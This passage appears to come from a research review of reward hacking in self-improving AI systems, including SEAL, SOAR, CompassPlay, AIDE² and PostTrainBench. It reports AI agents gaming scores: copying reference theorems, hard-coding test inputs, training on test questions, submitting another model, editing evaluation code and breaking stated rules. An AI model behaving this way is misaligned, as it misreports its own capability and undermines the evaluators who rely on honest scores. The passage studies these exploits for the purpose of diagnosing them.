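| Instruction to the model | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 47.0% |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 51.8% |
| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Rewrite the passage in several ways | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Write questions and answers | 37.3% | 48.7% |

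Writing questions and answers improved most, as one would expect if the model was learning to guess the test questions. But it still scored well below rewriting the passage, so guessing the questions was not the best strategy. Length also accounts for some of SEAL's gain. Asking an untrained model for a long list worked better than training it with the standard instruction.

The reward also doesn't measure whether the notes are true. A false statement lowers the score only if it affects the answer to a test question. No experiment measured how often this happened.

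Zweiger and colleagues would like to use SEAL on texts without questions, and suggest that the model could write the questions itself. The model would then control both the update and the test, so it could score well by asking easy questions and putting the answers in its notes.

### When the model also designs the template

In SEAL, people write the instruction that tells the model what kind of notes to make. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write this instruction too, along with the training settings, and call the combination a template. In each round, the model proposed five templates and used each one to write three sets of notes on every passage. They then fine-tuned the model on the templates and notes that led to the highest accuracy.

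In one version, Cheong and colleagues also gave the model an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. They started the archive with templates from the SEAL study. They used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and left the original passage out of the training data, so their figures aren't directly comparable with SEAL's. The table shows accuracy on 200 passages not used for training.

| Rounds of training | "Implications" template | "Rewrite" template | Model's template, no archive | Model's template, archive |
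|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The model's own templates peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human template. Human templates also contributed to that peak, because the model's successful templates asked for paraphrases followed by implications, much like the two human templates at the top of the archive. The initial 4.4% came from a learning rate so high that it damaged the model. Similar failures entered the archive as bad examples, and the model then switched to safer settings.

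The templates quickly became alike. The average similarity of the instructions within a round, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. With the archive, the training settings became identical. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to the selection step, in which a template that was slightly better on many passages filled most of the training set, so the model learned to repeat it. The archive made this worse because no new template beat the two human ones at the top, so the model kept seeing the same examples.

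This loss of variety is not in itself specification gaming, because the models had stopped finding ways to raise the score and weren't exploiting it. The designers wanted variety as a way to find better templates. Losing it would have been harmless if the models had settled on an excellent template, but the search stopped too early.

Training similarly lowered accuracy with the "Rewrite" template, even on the passages used for training, where it fell from 49.6% to 43.3%. Cheong and colleagues suspect that selection favoured short, safe rewrites, which distorted fewer facts but omitted more. Each winning set of notes did well in its own comparison, but training on the winners produced a model that wrote worse notes.

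### How normalized gain depends on the starting accuracy

The archive also showed the model each template's normalized gain, which is the share of the possible improvement that the template achieved:

(after − before) / (1 − before)

Two entries in the archive show how much the starting accuracy matters. The "Rewrite" template led to an accuracy of 49.37% and a template asking for a long list of implications led to 49.29%. From the stored gains, one can work out that the model started at about 32.17% for the "Rewrite" template and 32.05% for the long list:

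- "Rewrite": (0.4937 − 0.3217) / (1 − 0.3217) ≈ 0.2536
- long list: (0.4929 − 0.3205) / (1 − 0.3205) ≈ 0.2537

The long list has the higher gain but the lower final accuracy. Both templates started from the same model, so the difference in starting accuracy is probably noise, but it reversed the ranking.

Larger differences in starting accuracy affect the gain far more. A model that ends at 50% has a gain of 0.375 if it started at 20%, but only 0.167 if it started at 40%. A learner that could lower its own starting accuracy would raise its gain, just as it would raise its bonus in SCoRe. This incentive shrinks as the final accuracy rises, and disappears at 100%, where the gain is 1 from any start. Cheong and colleagues ranked templates by accuracy and used normalized gain only as information for the model, so their training didn't reward a low start.

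### Rewarding a teacher for a student's progress

One model can also write training data for another. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) describes a teacher rewarded for the change in a student's performance, with a negative reward when the student gets worse. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with a system called SOAR. A teacher writes practice problems, a student trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a set of hard mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning achieves little on such problems because the student's attempts contain no correct answers to reinforce.

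*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* contrasts this with indirect rewards, which reward the teacher for some sign that a problem is useful. The usual sign is difficulty, for example that the student solves the problem about half the time. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) explains that many software engineering tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to the skill being taught, such as requiring knowledge of an obscure field. A teacher could get a high reward for writing these tasks even if the student learned nothing useful from them.

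The teacher in *OpenSIR* (2025) earns a reward for writing problems that the student solves about 70% of the time, and an extra reward for diversity. Without the extra reward, the teacher kept writing similar problems. This is closer to gaming than the loss of variety in Cheong and colleagues' study, because a repeated problem of the right difficulty can still earn the teacher its reward.

Measured progress closes both loopholes, since neither irrelevant nor repetitive problems would help the student much on the test. But measuring it takes a lot of compute and can be imprecise. *CompassPlay* (2026) built its own version of SOAR because no public code was available. Each step of the teacher's training required 16 student training runs. Those runs produced only two to four different reward values for 256 problems, so a useless problem in a good group received the same reward as a useful one.

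*CompassPlay* proposes a cheaper estimate of progress. Let g be the gradient of the student's loss on a new problem, and g_ref the gradient of its loss on reference problems that represent the target skill. A small training step of size η on the new problem lowers the reference loss by about

η × (g · g_ref)

This product also grows with the size of g, so the teacher's reward is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. The reward is highest when training on the new problem would move the student's parameters in the same direction as training on the reference problems.

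In a coding experiment, the teacher never saw the reference problems. The student averaged 58.4% accuracy on coding tests and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% when the reward was based on difficulty. The researchers' own version of SOAR used more computing time and ended with lower accuracy, but they ran it only once.

In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the teacher saw a theorem that the student had already proved, and its proof supplied the reference gradient. The teacher learned to copy the theorem, often just renaming its parts. A copy has nearly the same gradient as the original, so it earned a high reward while giving the student nothing new to learn. By the 75th round, 96% of the teacher's eligible problems were near-copies. With the difficulty reward, the rate fell below 1% by the 40th round.

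To reduce the copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by

1 − (overlap in wording between the new theorem and the one shown)

An exact copy then earns nothing.

These copying rates are the closest thing to a direct comparison of how well the two kinds of reward resist gaming, and the difficulty reward did better. The estimate of progress failed because the teacher could see what would determine its score. Actually training a student on the copies would not have fixed this if the student were then tested on the same theorem. Measured progress is therefore a better reward than difficulty only if the test problems are hidden from the teacher and cover the skill that matters.

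The same issue comes up when the student is a person. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) concludes that rewarding a tutor for a student's learning gain is right but not enough. Whether the reward favours teaching over giving the answer depends on how learning is measured. If the test repeats the question the student has just discussed, a tutor can score well by telling the student the answer. The study's student was a fixed language model, and the paper warns that a tutor may adapt to that model's particular mistakes.

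### Agents that edit code to raise a score

Coding agents often repeatedly edit a program, measure it, and build on the version with the best score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the score improved when the program had not. Despite the title, these agents edited a program for a task, not themselves.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. In the first set, which had 43 tasks, an agent had to speed up a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The agent could measure the program's speed in isolation, while the researchers also measured whether the program sped up the training of a complete model. The second set had 10 tasks from programming contests. The agent saw its score on some test cases, and the researchers held back the full set. They counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and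 the hidden one did not.

Across three leading models of late 2025, this happened in 73.8% of the speed tasks and 46.8% of the contest tasks. On the speed tasks, the gap between the visible and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some agents switched off calculations needed for training or wrote code that worked only for the input sizes in the test.

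These rates include unintended failures as well as deliberate tricks. A program the agent wrote in good faith may run faster in isolation but make no difference in a larger system. In the contest tasks, the researchers describe the problem as overfitting to the visible cases, which more cases would reduce.

They also tried having the agent review its work for signs of cheating. The table shows the percentage of results that counted as reward hacking.

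| When the agent reviewed its work | Speed tasks | Contest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

There is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when 10% and 20% don't. Reviewing after each new best score helped most on the speed tasks but did the most harm on the contest tasks. The review didn't change the score the agents were trying to raise.

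### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code. These rewrites change only the software around the underlying language model. The system keeps an archive of agents and builds new versions from them. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that such systems choose what to keep by an agent's score on software tasks, which is a proxy for its ability to improve its own code. A rewrite could raise the task score while making the agent worse at finding the next improvement. Some later systems instead judge an agent by how well its descendants do.

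Srikanth and colleagues built AIDE², a system in which an outer agent rewrites the code of a research agent. The research agent then works on a set of machine-learning and programming tasks with a fixed budget, and receives only a public score for each task as it works. The system grades it on separate private data and keeps the rewrite only if the average private grade is higher than the best so far.

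In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used for selection. One was a weather-forecasting problem unlike any selection task, so the gains weren't just overfitting to the private grades.

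Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on the kind of speed task described above, which the system had not used for selection. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for a middle version and 32% for the final one. The engineers' agent was also at 39%. Selecting on hidden results may have favoured agents whose work held up outside the visible test. The final agent's prompts also remind it that a private test will decide the score, which could lower the rate too. The researchers couldn't tell which rewrites were responsible. The test had only 38 cases, so the fall from the first agent to the final one is about nine cases, in a single line of agents.

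In one rewrite, the agent changed the evaluation itself. The private scoring script for one task gave no credit for any test case if a single case crashed, and the agent patched this flaw. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken test when it could have exploited it. The repair was good, but it shows that the agent could alter the program that graded it, which a sealed audit is supposed to prevent.

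They also tested whether a better research agent was better at self-improvement. They had the middle version do the rewriting in three runs and the engineers' agent do it in three others. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. With so few runs, the comparison is inconclusive, but it gives no sign that a higher task score made the agent better at improving agents.

### Agents that train another model

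*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more open-ended task. Each agent received internet access, ten hours on one high-end GPU, a target benchmark and a small language model that had only basic training. The agent could choose any data and training method, and its score was the trained model's performance on the benchmark. The rules banned training on the test data, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model.

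The researchers combined four small models with seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, software tool use, writing and health advice. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when given a few examples in the prompt, and the official trained versions scored 51.1%. Agents sometimes beat the official versions on one narrow skill. One agent trained a model to 89% on calling software functions, compared with 67% for the official version. That isn't gaming, because the task was to do well on one benchmark, but the score doesn't measure any abilities the model lost in other areas.

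Another language model checked each run for cheating, and a run that failed the check got only the untrained model's score. In an extended evaluation, the checker flagged 23 cases of contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data, across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. These counts are estimates, because the checker can miss contamination or flag clean runs.

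Some agents cheated by loading the test questions and training on them directly, and others copied questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. One agent looked up which test questions its model had failed and wrote training data to fix those failures. Another couldn't get its training to work and submitted the official trained model instead. In earlier trials with simpler instructions, an agent changed the evaluation code to raise its score.

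Some violations may have been accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on a dataset whose section labelled "train" contained the test questions. The same agent wrote early in a run that it wasn't allowed to use a paid service to generate training data, but did so hours later, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window.

The set-up made it easy to fit the test. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), the agents received a file that scored their model on the benchmark's test set, so they could run the test during their ten hours and adjust the training data in response. SEAL's model could not do this when it wrote its notes.

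### Which exploits depend on scoring an update?

One way to tell is to ask whether the same trick would work if the agent only handed in finished work, as in ordinary coding tasks. *SpecBench* (2026), from the group that studied the code-editing loops, gave agents 30 programming projects, each with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but they often scored much lower on the hidden ones. One agent, asked to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, produced 2,900 lines that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding agents in ordinary reinforcement learning copied published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to solve.

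| Exploit when the score follows an update | Equivalent in ordinary work |
|---|---|
| Train a model on the test questions | Store the answers in a lookup table |
| Submit someone else's trained model | Copy a published fix |
| Change the evaluation code | Change the evaluation code |
| Make the model forget something the test doesn't cover | Break a feature the test doesn't cover |
| Copy a reference problem because its gradient matches | None |
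| Lower the starting score to show more improvement | None |

By this criterion, most of the cheating in PostTrainBench came from weak or exposed tests, not from scoring an update. Hiding the test questions would prevent much of it, as it would in ordinary work. Copying a reference theorem, by contrast, earns a reward only when the score estimates what a student would learn from it. Similarly, lowering the starting score works only if the reward compares performance before and after the update.

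An exploit can be harder to find when it is carried out through a model update, even if it has an ordinary equivalent. Anyone who opens the fake compiler can see the stored answers, but a model trained on the test questions holds the answers in billions of parameters, where they look no different from legitimate learning. For this reason, the checker in PostTrainBench examined each agent's training scripts and data as well as the model it submitted.
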